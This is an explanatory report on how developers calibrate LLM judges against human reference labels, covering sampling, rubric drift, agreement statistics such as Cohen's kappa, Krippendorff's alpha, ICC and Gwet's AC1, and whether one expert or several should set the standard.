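# One expert or several: human reference labels for calibrating automated evaluation of AI outputs

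## How human labels are used to calibrate an automated judge

An LLM judge is a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores or labels another AI system's outputs according to written instructions. A developer gives the judge a question, the tested system's answer, and the criteria for a good answer. The judge returns a pass or fail, a mark on a scale, or a preference between two answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, benchmark scoring and automated red-teaming (the search for harmful behaviour) among the current uses of such judges.

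An automated judge's verdicts are useful only if they resemble those of competent people. Developers therefore have people label a small set of outputs, the calibration sample, and compare the judge's verdict on each output with the human label, known as the reference label. Many authors call this label "ground truth" or a "gold label". Practitioners and researchers disagree about whether it should come from one expert or several, perhaps from different fields, and about how to handle items that experts label differently.

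### Why judges need human labels

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three ways of grading an AI system. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive. Language models can grade large numbers of open-ended answers, but their verdicts may vary from run to run and they need calibration against human graders.

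In an early systematic test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chatbots answer 80 questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers in pairs. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Newer work has found similar parity on some tasks. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 criteria, and a single judge verdict matched a reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average.

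An automated judge that matches people on one task may not match them on another task, or even on another criterion within the same task. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three automated judges with 12 people on explanations of software failures. The judges and the people largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped the reader act. On brevity, the judges passed about 90% of the explanations, while the people passed 58%.

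Developers still need human labels even if they check one automated judge against another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three automated judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper interprets this as a pattern the judges share among themselves. The low agreement among the humans also limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate with their consensus.

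### The workflow, step by step

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers 10,000 health questions a month. The company draws 200 answers at random and asks two health professionals, A and B, to mark each one pass or fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| A fails | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

A and B give the same label to 160 answers and different labels to 40. Those 40 are the contested items.

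The first step is to draw a sample, and advice on its size varies. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends 30 to 50 items, with more failures than passes so that the judge learns to catch bad outputs. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, by Husain and Shankar (2025), who teach evaluation to engineers, says 100 or more are needed. Including extra failures helps with tuning, but the sample's pass rate then no longer estimates that of the live system, so the company in the example draws its sample at random.

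The next step is to write the rubric, the criteria that both the raters and the judge will apply. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. A precise rubric is hard to write in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners building automated graders and found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, which they called "criteria drift". Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the listed items be proper nouns. A team that revises its rubric in this way has to relabel the earlier outputs, or the sample will mix two standards.

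The raters then label the sample, ideally without seeing one another's labels or the judge's. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that they write a short reason beside each label, which later helps the developer find out why the judge went wrong. Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail labels to a five-point scale. They say raters differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 and often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision.

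Once people have labeled the sample, the developer runs the judge on part of it, reads the items where the judge disagrees with the human label, rewrites the judge's instructions, and runs it again. Chrome for Developers suggests 85% agreement as a possible target. In *NewsBench* (2026), a project that evaluates how AI systems report the news, an AI coding agent proposes the changes to the instructions, and the process repeats until agreement stops improving or reaches a set level.

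Repeated tuning can produce a judge that works well only on the tuning items, so the developer measures agreement on items kept aside. SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for checking a judge, divides the labelled data into 10–20% for examples, 40–45% for tuning and 40–45% for a final test that the developer runs once. With 200 items, that could be 30, 85 and 85. Running the test only once matters because using its results to revise the judge effectively turns the test items into tuning data. This happens in *NewsBench*, which measures agreement on held-out examples in every round and uses the result to guide the next revision. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested its judge on about 146 held-out items. The judge reached an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 0.81 when sorting news sources into six types and 0.97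 when identifying state-controlled ones.

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with a human. Chrome for Developers proposes a "final exam" of 20 fresh items. A judge that agrees with the human on 17 of them scores 85%, but its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

The developer runs the judge on the full set only after checking it against the human labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project in which Panthi and Abdelfattah defined a three-way rubric, had people label 115 cases, measured agreement, and then applied a majority vote of five models to all 1,902 cases. The developer checks the judge again if the underlying model changes or the product changes substantially.

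### Four uses of the labels

Developers use human labels in four ways: to provide examples in the judge's prompt, to choose between judges, to set a pass threshold and to correct the final score. Errors in the labels cause different problems in each case.

Examples in the prompt help show the judge how to apply the rubric, but their effect is limited. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of nearly identical answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time without examples and 77.5% with three worked examples in the prompt. They cautioned that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students, evaluated by a judge that also had three calibration examples in its prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, that judge still gave an average of 1.44 for correctness, compared with the human average of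 1.24.

Researchers also use human labels to choose between judges. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and three candidate judges graded responses to 101 tasks. Two of the candidates agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the researchers picked the cheaper of the two. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, one author labelled 504 responses, half of them cases on which two judges had disagreed. After weighting, DeepSeek's model matched the author on 91.4% of verdicts and Anthropic's Claude on 90.0%. When they differed from the author, DeepSeek's model tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. The researchers chose DeepSeek's model, partly because its strictness made their results conservative. Because the gap was only 1.4 points and the two judges tended to err in opposite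 directions, a more lenient labeller could well have reversed the ranking.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on an AI dental hygiene coach, proposes keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another, a test that requires at least two experts.

When a judge returns a number, someone has to choose the cutoff for a pass. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 6 out of 10 on every dimension and compares the resulting verdicts with those of people who used the same cutoff. The choice can change the reported results considerably. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that build web pages, raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers the average success rate from 58% to 45% for the same work. Human labels can help choose the cutoff. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), on translating mathematics into formal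 language, tried a range of cutoffs for BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap, and kept the one that best matched expert judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that choosing a cutoff and reporting its performance on the same small set gives optimistic results.

The remaining use leaves the judge as it is and repairs the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the fact that a judge's passes come from two sources: good answers that it rightly accepts and bad answers that it wrongly accepts. Write q1 for the share of good answers that the judge passes, q0 for the share of bad answers that it fails, and p for its overall pass rate. Solving for the true pass rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

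corrected pass rate = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the health example, A's labels can serve as the reference, with all 200 items used for simplicity. If the judge passes 126 of the 140 answers that A passed, q1 is 0.9, and if it fails 42 of the 60 that A failed, q0 is 0.7. The judge passes 72% of the month's 10,000 answers, so the corrected rate is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 70%. It passes 66% of the answers from the chatbot's next version, which corrects to 60%. The raw pass rate falls by six points when the real fall, by A's standard, is ten.

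The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 78% around that first 70%. Nearly all of that width comes from the 200 human labels, so having the judge score another 10,000 answers would barely narrow it. The method also assumes that each answer has one true human verdict.

For judges that score on a scale, other methods learn a mapping from the judge's scores to human ones. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) found that with 100 labelled items, a simple linear correction reproduced the spread of human scores about twice as well as a flexible neural model. With 1,500 items, the neural model did better on every measure. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) instead maps a judge's score at a given percentile to the human score at the same percentile.

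### Another meaning of "calibrate"

In this report, calibrating a judge means bringing its verdicts or scores into line with human labels. In statistics and machine learning, "calibration" often means the match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, when a judge that is calibrated in this second sense gives verdicts with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Many judges are not calibrated in this sense. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence and were right much less often. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats confidence as a measurement problem distinct from agreement with humans. The two can differ, since a judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the second sense but a poor substitute for a person. *Judge Calibration*,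 a page in the documentation of the annotation tool Potato, uses the word in both senses.

### One expert or several

Every step so far has taken the reference label as given. In the health example, A and B disagree on 40 of the 200 answers, so the chatbot's pass rate depends on how the company resolves those disagreements. The rate is 70% using A's labels, 60% using B's, 55% if both must pass an answer, and 75% if either one is enough.

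Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert, a "benevolent dictator", whose verdict is final. Chrome for Developers recommends asking three or more experts and using their majority vote as the label. Guerdan and colleagues would keep the disagreement by letting raters mark every verdict that a reasonable reading of the rubric allows, then comparing the judge with all the verdicts they marked.

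## How agreement statistics measure disagreement between raters

A month after its first sample, the company with the health chatbot draws another 200 answers at random, and the same two professionals mark each one pass or fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The raters disagree on 50 answers this time, up from 40. An agreement statistic reduces a table like this to one number, which researchers often cite as evidence that their labels are good enough to serve as a reference. Different statistics can rank the same two samples in opposite orders.

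### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is the share of items that both raters label alike:

percent agreement = (120 + 30) / 200 = 75%

Raters can reach high agreement without exercising any judgement. Someone who passed all 200 answers unread would agree with A on 160 (80%), a higher rate than B's, although B read every answer. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes on measurement in health, makes the same point with an observer who always answers "no". The notes also criticise a review of caesarean sections that reported agreement of 60% to 82.5% between pairs of panel members. If the members had each judged 80% of the operations appropriate at random, they would still have agreed on 68%.

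Zheng and colleagues also reported raw percentages. Pairs of people comparing chatbot answers agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them. Chance explains some of the gap, since two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two options but only a third of the time when there are three.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now the most widely used statistic of its kind:

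kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the agreement expected if the two raters kept their own pass rates but their verdicts were unrelated. A passes 80% of the answers and B passes 65%, so by chance they would both pass an answer 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% of the time and both fail it 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of the time, which makes chance agreement 59%. Their observed agreement is 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or 0.39. In the first month's sample, A and B agreed on 80% of the answers, chance agreement was 54%, and kappa was 0.57. The imaginary rater who passes everything gets a kappa of exactly 0.

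Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and falls below 0 when they agree less often than unrelated raters would. Its lowest possible value is −chance / (1 − chance), which is −1 if chance agreement is 50%. According to York's notes, the size of a negative value has no useful meaning. A strongly negative kappa on a pass-or-fail rubric is still worth checking, because one rater may have reversed the labels.

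### Kappa and leniency

Kappa does not account for which rater passed the items they disagreed on. In this month's table, there were 50 such items, of which A passed 40 and B passed 10. If the raters were equally lenient, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 40,000 samples.

Suppose instead that the 50 contested answers had divided evenly, with A passing 25 and B passing the other 25. Each rater would then pass 72.5% of the sample. Agreement would still be 75%, but kappa would be 0.37, slightly lower than with the lenient rater, because raters are expected to agree more often by chance when their pass rates are equal. A company that saw only the lenient-rater kappa of 0.39 could not tell that its chatbot's pass rate is 80% by one professional's labels and 65% by the other's.

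Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, tested for differences in raters' totals separately from agreement on individual cases. They reanalysed a study in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients (43%), and kappa was about 0.21. The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 patients in the "certain" class, and the New Orleans neurologist put 44 there. Landis and Koch called this difference in totals "interobserver bias". For a calibration sample, the equivalent is to report each rater's pass rate next to kappa.

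### Several raters, and missing labels

Cohen's kappa handles two raters. For larger groups, the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version in 1971 that works with pairs. For each item, it takes the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave the same label. With n raters, of whom a pass the item and f fail it:

agreement on the item = [a(a − 1) + f(f − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

If two of three raters pass an answer and the third fails it, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so agreement on that answer is one third. Observed agreement is the average of these values over all items. Fleiss calculated chance agreement by pooling all raters' labels, squaring the share in each category, and adding the squares.

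Say the company adds a third professional, C. All three pass 100 answers, two of the three pass another 40, one passes another 30, and nobody passes the remaining 30. Average agreement is 77%. Passes make up 68% of the 600 labels, so chance agreement is 57%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.46. The formula pools all the labels, so different people can rate different items, but kappa doesn't show how lenient any individual rater is.

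Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used Fleiss' kappa on a side task in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, a study of how doctors graded chatbot answers. Three language models sorted grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative, and agreed 80% of the time, as A and B did in the first month. But each model labeled between 71% and 91% of the criteria normative, so chance agreement was 65% and kappa was only 0.43.

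Calibration samples often have gaps, since a second expert may have time for only part of the set. Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows for this. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Users of Krippendorff's alpha choose how to measure the distance between two labels. For categories, the distance between any two different labels is 1. For numerical scores, users usually choose the squared difference, so a disagreement between 2 and 9 counts 49 times as much as one between 8 and 9. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) lists the cases alpha covers: any number of raters, any kind of scale, incomplete data, and samples of any size.

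However, alpha uses only items with at least two labels, as AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, points out. If A labels all 200 answers and B labels 40 of them, alpha measures agreement on only those 40. On the company's complete table, alpha is 0.37, close to kappa.

These statistics all compare labels that different people gave to the same item, so they can't be calculated for a sample labelled by one person. With one rater, Fleiss' formula divides by zero and alpha discards the whole sample. The company could ask A to label the answers again a month later and compare the two rounds, as radiological studies do. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, for example, compared three readers with one another and also compared first readings with second ones. Comparing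 a person's two rounds measures their consistency, so it would not reveal a mistaken standard that they apply every time.

| Statistic | Raters | Labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories | Uses items that both raters labelled |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories; ordered ones with weights | Uses items that both raters labelled |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, not always the same people | Categories | Standard formula needs equal numbers of labels per item |
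| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or numerical scores | Allowed; items with one label drop out |
| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scores | Standard formulas need every rater to score every item |

### Scores on a scale

On a scale, near misses matter less than wide ones, and plain kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)

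York's notes give an example in which general practitioners and health visitors rated the physical health of 366 people on a scale from poor to excellent. Unweighted kappa is 0.13. Weighting each disagreement by the number of steps between the two ratings raises kappa to 0.23, and weighting by the square of the steps raises it to 0.35. Because the same ratings can give such different values, a weighted kappa means little unless the researcher states the weights. According to the notes, researchers should choose the weights before seeing the data, but in practice people probably accept their software's default.

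For numerical scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall average + how good the item is + how lenient the rater is + noise

Each of the last three parts varies, and the ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items. Write I for the variance between items, L for the variance in leniency and N for the noise. There are two main versions:

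absolute agreement = I / (I + L + N)

consistency = I / (I + N)

Consistency measures whether raters put the items in the same order and the same distance apart, regardless of how lenient each rater is. Absolute agreement measures whether they give the same scores.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| B's score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Two raters, A and B, score the same five answers, and B always gives two points less than A. The variance between items is 2.5, the variance in leniency is 2, and there is no noise. Consistency is therefore 1, while absolute agreement is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2), or 0.56. B's severity hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, as long as B scores both. It matters a great deal if an answer needs a 6 to pass, because A then passes three of the five answers and B passes one.

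Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to calculate both versions. If the two are nearly equal, the raters are about equally lenient. If the consistency version is clearly higher, some raters mark systematically higher than others. A third version, which they call the classical ICC, has no term for leniency, and they warn against using it when raters differ in leniency. In the example above it would be 0.43, which matches neither of the other two.

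The ICC also depends on whether the researcher plans to use one person's scores or an average. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations for the management of ANCA-associated vasculitis*, four reviewers scored medical guidelines. The same ratings gave an ICC of 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of all four. Averaging k raters raises a single-rater ICC of r to about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so the second figure follows almost directly from the first. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning of surgically treated calcaneal fractures* reported mainly the average version, on the expectation that more than one rater would score each patient in future use. A company that plans to use one professional's scores as its reference needs the single-rater figure, even if four people took part in the reliability check.

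The true ICC cannot be negative because variances cannot be. The formulas still sometimes give a negative estimate, which Liljequist and colleagues attribute to chance in the sample, most often a small one.

The same breakdown can measure how much raters differ in leniency. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in pass-or-fail labels. The physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they shared, so raters who are similarly lenient on average can often disagree about particular answers.

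### High agreement with a low kappa

The company also runs a chatbot that answers simple questions about clinic opening hours, and nearly all its answers are fine. A and B label 200 of them.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 178 | 10 | 188 |
| A fails | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The raters agree on 180 answers, or 90%, well above their 75% on health questions. But each rater passes 94% of the sample, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.11. If both raters had passed the two answers that they both failed, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would drop to −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports a negative kappa from a similar table, in which the raters agreed on only one outcome.

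Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. York's notes illustrate it with a simple model in which both raters are right equally often, on good and bad answers alike. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are good and 0.25 when 95% are good, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. Real raters may find bad answers harder to spot than good ones, so their exact figures may differ, but kappa is still usually lower when most answers are good. A sample with extra failures, which Google's Chrome documentation recommends for tuning a judge, will therefore tend to have a higher kappa than a random sample of the same chatbot's answers.

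*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, which extends Fleiss' kappa, finds that the paradox persists with more raters and recommends looking at each category's contribution separately.

Gwet's remedy is a different estimate of chance agreement. Cohen's formula treats every verdict as if it might be a guess. Gwet assumed that raters are sure about some items and toss a coin on the rest. Two such guesses match half the time. The share of items on which someone guessed is unknown, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the passes and fails divide: 4m(1 − m), where m is the raters' average pass rate. That expression is 1 when half the items pass and close to 0 when nearly all do. Half of it is the new chance term, and the statistic that results is AC1:

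AC1 = (observed agreement − 2m(1 − m)) / (1 − 2m(1 − m))

For the opening-hours chatbot, estimated chance agreement falls from 88.7% to 11.3%, and AC1 is 0.89. The G-index, which is older and simpler, sets chance agreement at 50% for any pass-or-fail task.

| | Health questions | Opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.12 |
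| G-index | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends a statistic such as AC1 when more than 60% of items share one outcome. That threshold seems low, because in York's model, with raters who are right 90% of the time, kappa falls only from 0.64 to 0.63 when the share of good answers rises from 50% to 60%.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the amount AC1 subtracts from agreement, 2m(1 − m), is the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same pass rate would disagree. AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. In their example, two raters each pass 90% of the items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. In the opening-hours sample, the AC1 of 0.89 is only slightly above the 0.87 expected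 from two people who each passed a random 94% of the answers without reading them.

Their objection is strong if the company wants raters who can find bad answers. Of the 200 opening-hours answers, 22 were failed by at least one professional and only 2 by both. They barely agree on failures, and kappa reflects that. If the company only wants the chatbot's overall pass rate, the low kappa is needlessly alarming, because both professionals put it at 94%. Readers can answer both questions from the four counts in the table, which take up less space than a defence of any one coefficient.

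### Verbal labels and small samples

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch: below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the labels to help discuss their multiple sclerosis example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The kappa for the Winnipeg patients in that example is 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

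On the health questions, A and B's kappa of 0.39 counts as "fair" agreement. If B changed two of the 200 verdicts from fail to pass to match A's, kappa would round to 0.41 and the agreement would count as "moderate".

Other authors use different cut-offs. In York's version of the table, everything below 0.20 is "poor". The calcaneal fracture study uses Cicchetti's ICC cut-offs, under which 0.75 is already "excellent", while Liljequist and colleagues mention 0.8 or 0.9 as common thresholds for good or excellent reliability. None of these cut-offs was calculated from how much disagreement a particular use can tolerate. According to both York's notes and Liljequist and colleagues, the acceptable level depends on the use.

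The verbal scale used for kappa, with labels such as "moderate" and "substantial", can mislead when applied to another statistic. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two statistics on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by four pairs of raters. For one pair, kappa was 0.565, or "moderate", and AC1 was 0.757, or "substantial". The paper treats the higher value as an advantage of AC1 because it is closer to the pair's high percentage agreement. Vach and Gerke argue that the scale applies only to kappa and that researchers should stop using it for AC1, which usually gives higher values on the same data.

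Sampling error often makes the choice of word moot. York's notes give a simple standard error for kappa, with p for observed agreement, c for chance agreement and n for the number of items:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / (n(1 − c)²)]

For the health questions, the standard error is 0.075, so a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from 0.24 to 0.54. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that the early formulas tend to overstate the error. Their longer formula gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.52, which still runs from "fair" to "moderate". Chrome for Developers recommends 30 to 50 answers. With 40 answers in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.68 and cover four of the six labels.

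The opening-hours kappa of 0.11 is less precise than a sample of 200 might suggest. The same method gives an interval from −0.10 to 0.32, because the estimate depends heavily on a handful of failed answers. All these intervals account only for chance in which answers the company sampled, so replacing A and B with a different pair of professionals could produce a kappa well outside them.

### Questions the table cannot answer

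Kappa would still be 0.39 if A and B swapped all their labels, so it cannot help the company decide whose verdict to use on the 50 contested health answers. The 40-to-10 split shows that A is more lenient than B, but not whether A passes unsafe answers or B fails sound ones.

The table also doesn't show why the raters disagreed. Rater A may tolerate more risk than rater B, B may have misread the rubric, or one of them may have been tired. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) distinguish tasks where each item has a correct answer, so that disagreement is noise, from tasks where several judgements are valid and disagreement reflects real differences of view. Both kinds of task can produce the same counts, so raters' written reasons for their labels are a better guide to why they disagreed than any agreement coefficient.

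High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Resnick and colleagues show that labels that meet the usual thresholds for kappa or alpha can still give a misleading score for the system being tested. Mistakes that raters share are the hardest to notice, because they count as agreement. Suppose A and B both trained under an old dosing guideline, and 15 of the 120 health answers they both passed recommend a dose now thought unsafe. If B learns the new guideline and correctly fails those 15, B's labels become more accurate, but agreement falls from 75% to 67.5% and kappa from 0.39 to 0.29.

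## The case for one expert

A company can avoid arguments over contested items by having only one person label them. Husain and Shankar argue for such a "benevolent dictator" in *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), an entry in their FAQ. They suggest a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, and a customer service director for a support bot. The company with the health chatbot would choose either A or B, and would never discover the 50 answers on which the two differ.

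### Why one person should decide

People in a company often disagree about what its AI should do, and a judge tuned on a mixture of their views gets contradictory examples. Chrome for Developers, which prefers three experts, gives the example of one designer who takes "playful" to mean creative language and another who takes it to mean bright colours. With a single expert, the judge has only one standard to learn.

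A single expert also can't reach a deadlock. If A and B discussed each of their 50 contested answers for three minutes, they would each spend two and a half hours on discussion before anyone had improved the chatbot. With one expert, that time can go into labelling more answers. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), Husain warned that a committee can make the work so expensive that a team can't do it.

Working with one person makes revision quick. Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes an LLM judge he built for the software company Honeycomb to check AI-written database queries. Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, reviewed the judge's verdicts and reasons in a spreadsheet and added his own, and Husain rewrote the judge's instructions to match. After three rounds, Carter and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time. However, Carter could see the judge's verdict before giving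 his own, so some of the agreement may have come from him adjusting his verdicts to match the judge's. He said reading its reasoning made him realise he had been inconsistent about some edge cases.

The last reason is accountability. Christopher Lovejoy, a doctor who now builds AI products, argues in AI Engineer's talk *Building a Domain-Native AI Organization* (2026) that shared responsibility for quality means that nobody is really responsible. He describes a company with two senior clinicians, neither of whom clearly had the final say. Work on improving the AI went slowly, and both left after 12 to 18 months, which he attributes partly to their lack of ownership.

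Lovejoy's story is a good argument for giving one person the final say, but a company can do that and still have several people label the examples. Husain and Shankar describe this arrangement in *AI Evals*, the current version of their FAQ. The raters label them independently, discuss the ones they disagree on, rewrite the rubric and relabel the affected examples. If they still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason. This costs more than using a single rater, but the company learns which answers the raters disagree on.

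All of this evidence comes from practitioners' experience. Husain had helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations by the time he wrote his guide, but neither he nor Lovejoy reports comparing one expert with several on the same product.

### Exceptions, and the "too broad" argument

The original FAQ entry says that larger organisations, and those that work across several domains or cultures, may need several raters and should then measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. It also says that one expert is often enough even in larger companies. The current FAQ adds that someone who knows the users' language and culture should set the standard for outputs in that language. It describes its advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

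A company can also have many experts and still give each output to only one of them. Tandem makes software that writes up medical consultations. Lovejoy describes how the company began with one doctor who reviewed the notes and rewrote the prompts. As the product spread to more specialties and countries, one person could no longer cover them all, so Tandem gave other doctors control of their own parts of the product.

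The FAQ also makes a stronger claim, that a company's product may be too broad if the company feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, but gives no evidence for it. Husain (2026) comes closest to explaining it in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, which argues that outputs that are hard for developers to check are often hard for users to check too. One of his examples is a tool that turned patients' records into workers' compensation reports, often 50 pages or longer. He advised its founder to have the tool show the doctor individual facts, each linked to a page in the records, and point out contradictions before assembling a report. It is much easier for one person to check whether a page supports a fact than to judge a whole report.

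But even a narrow question can require several kinds of knowledge. If a pregnant user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure medicine, the company may want both a pharmacist and an obstetrician to check the answer. Splitting the answer into separate claims would make their work easier, but the company would still need both. Shankar and Husain (2026) acknowledge in *Evals for AI Engineers* that in legal document review, medical advice and financial analysis, "no one person has the expertise to catch every type of error". The FAQ, however, lists legal documents as an example of a job for a single expert.

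### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues' 2024 study of criteria drift gives another reason to use a small group. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes automated checks for them. The user grades some outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen picks the checks that best match those grades.

The researchers advertised on Twitter and took the first nine volunteers with experience building products with language models. They included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each worked alone for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud while working on checks for a system that picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. The system ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date.

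Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Another participant noticed that the system sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and began to wonder what a rule against hashtags should cover. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Several people realised they needed to change earlier grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this finding with Attune, a tool that helps users work out scoring rules from examples.

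One person can act on a change of mind immediately. Suppose A has labelled 60 of the 200 health answers and failed every one that didn't tell the user to see a doctor. A then decides that someone with a mild cold doesn't need that advice, rewrites the rule, and rereads the answers that failed under the old one. If three people were labelling, all three would have to accept the new rule and recheck their own labels. They might also have changed their standards at different times and in different directions. Two EvalGen participants interpreted the hashtag rule differently. One wanted the system to leave out Nike if the tweet said "#Nike", while the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol.

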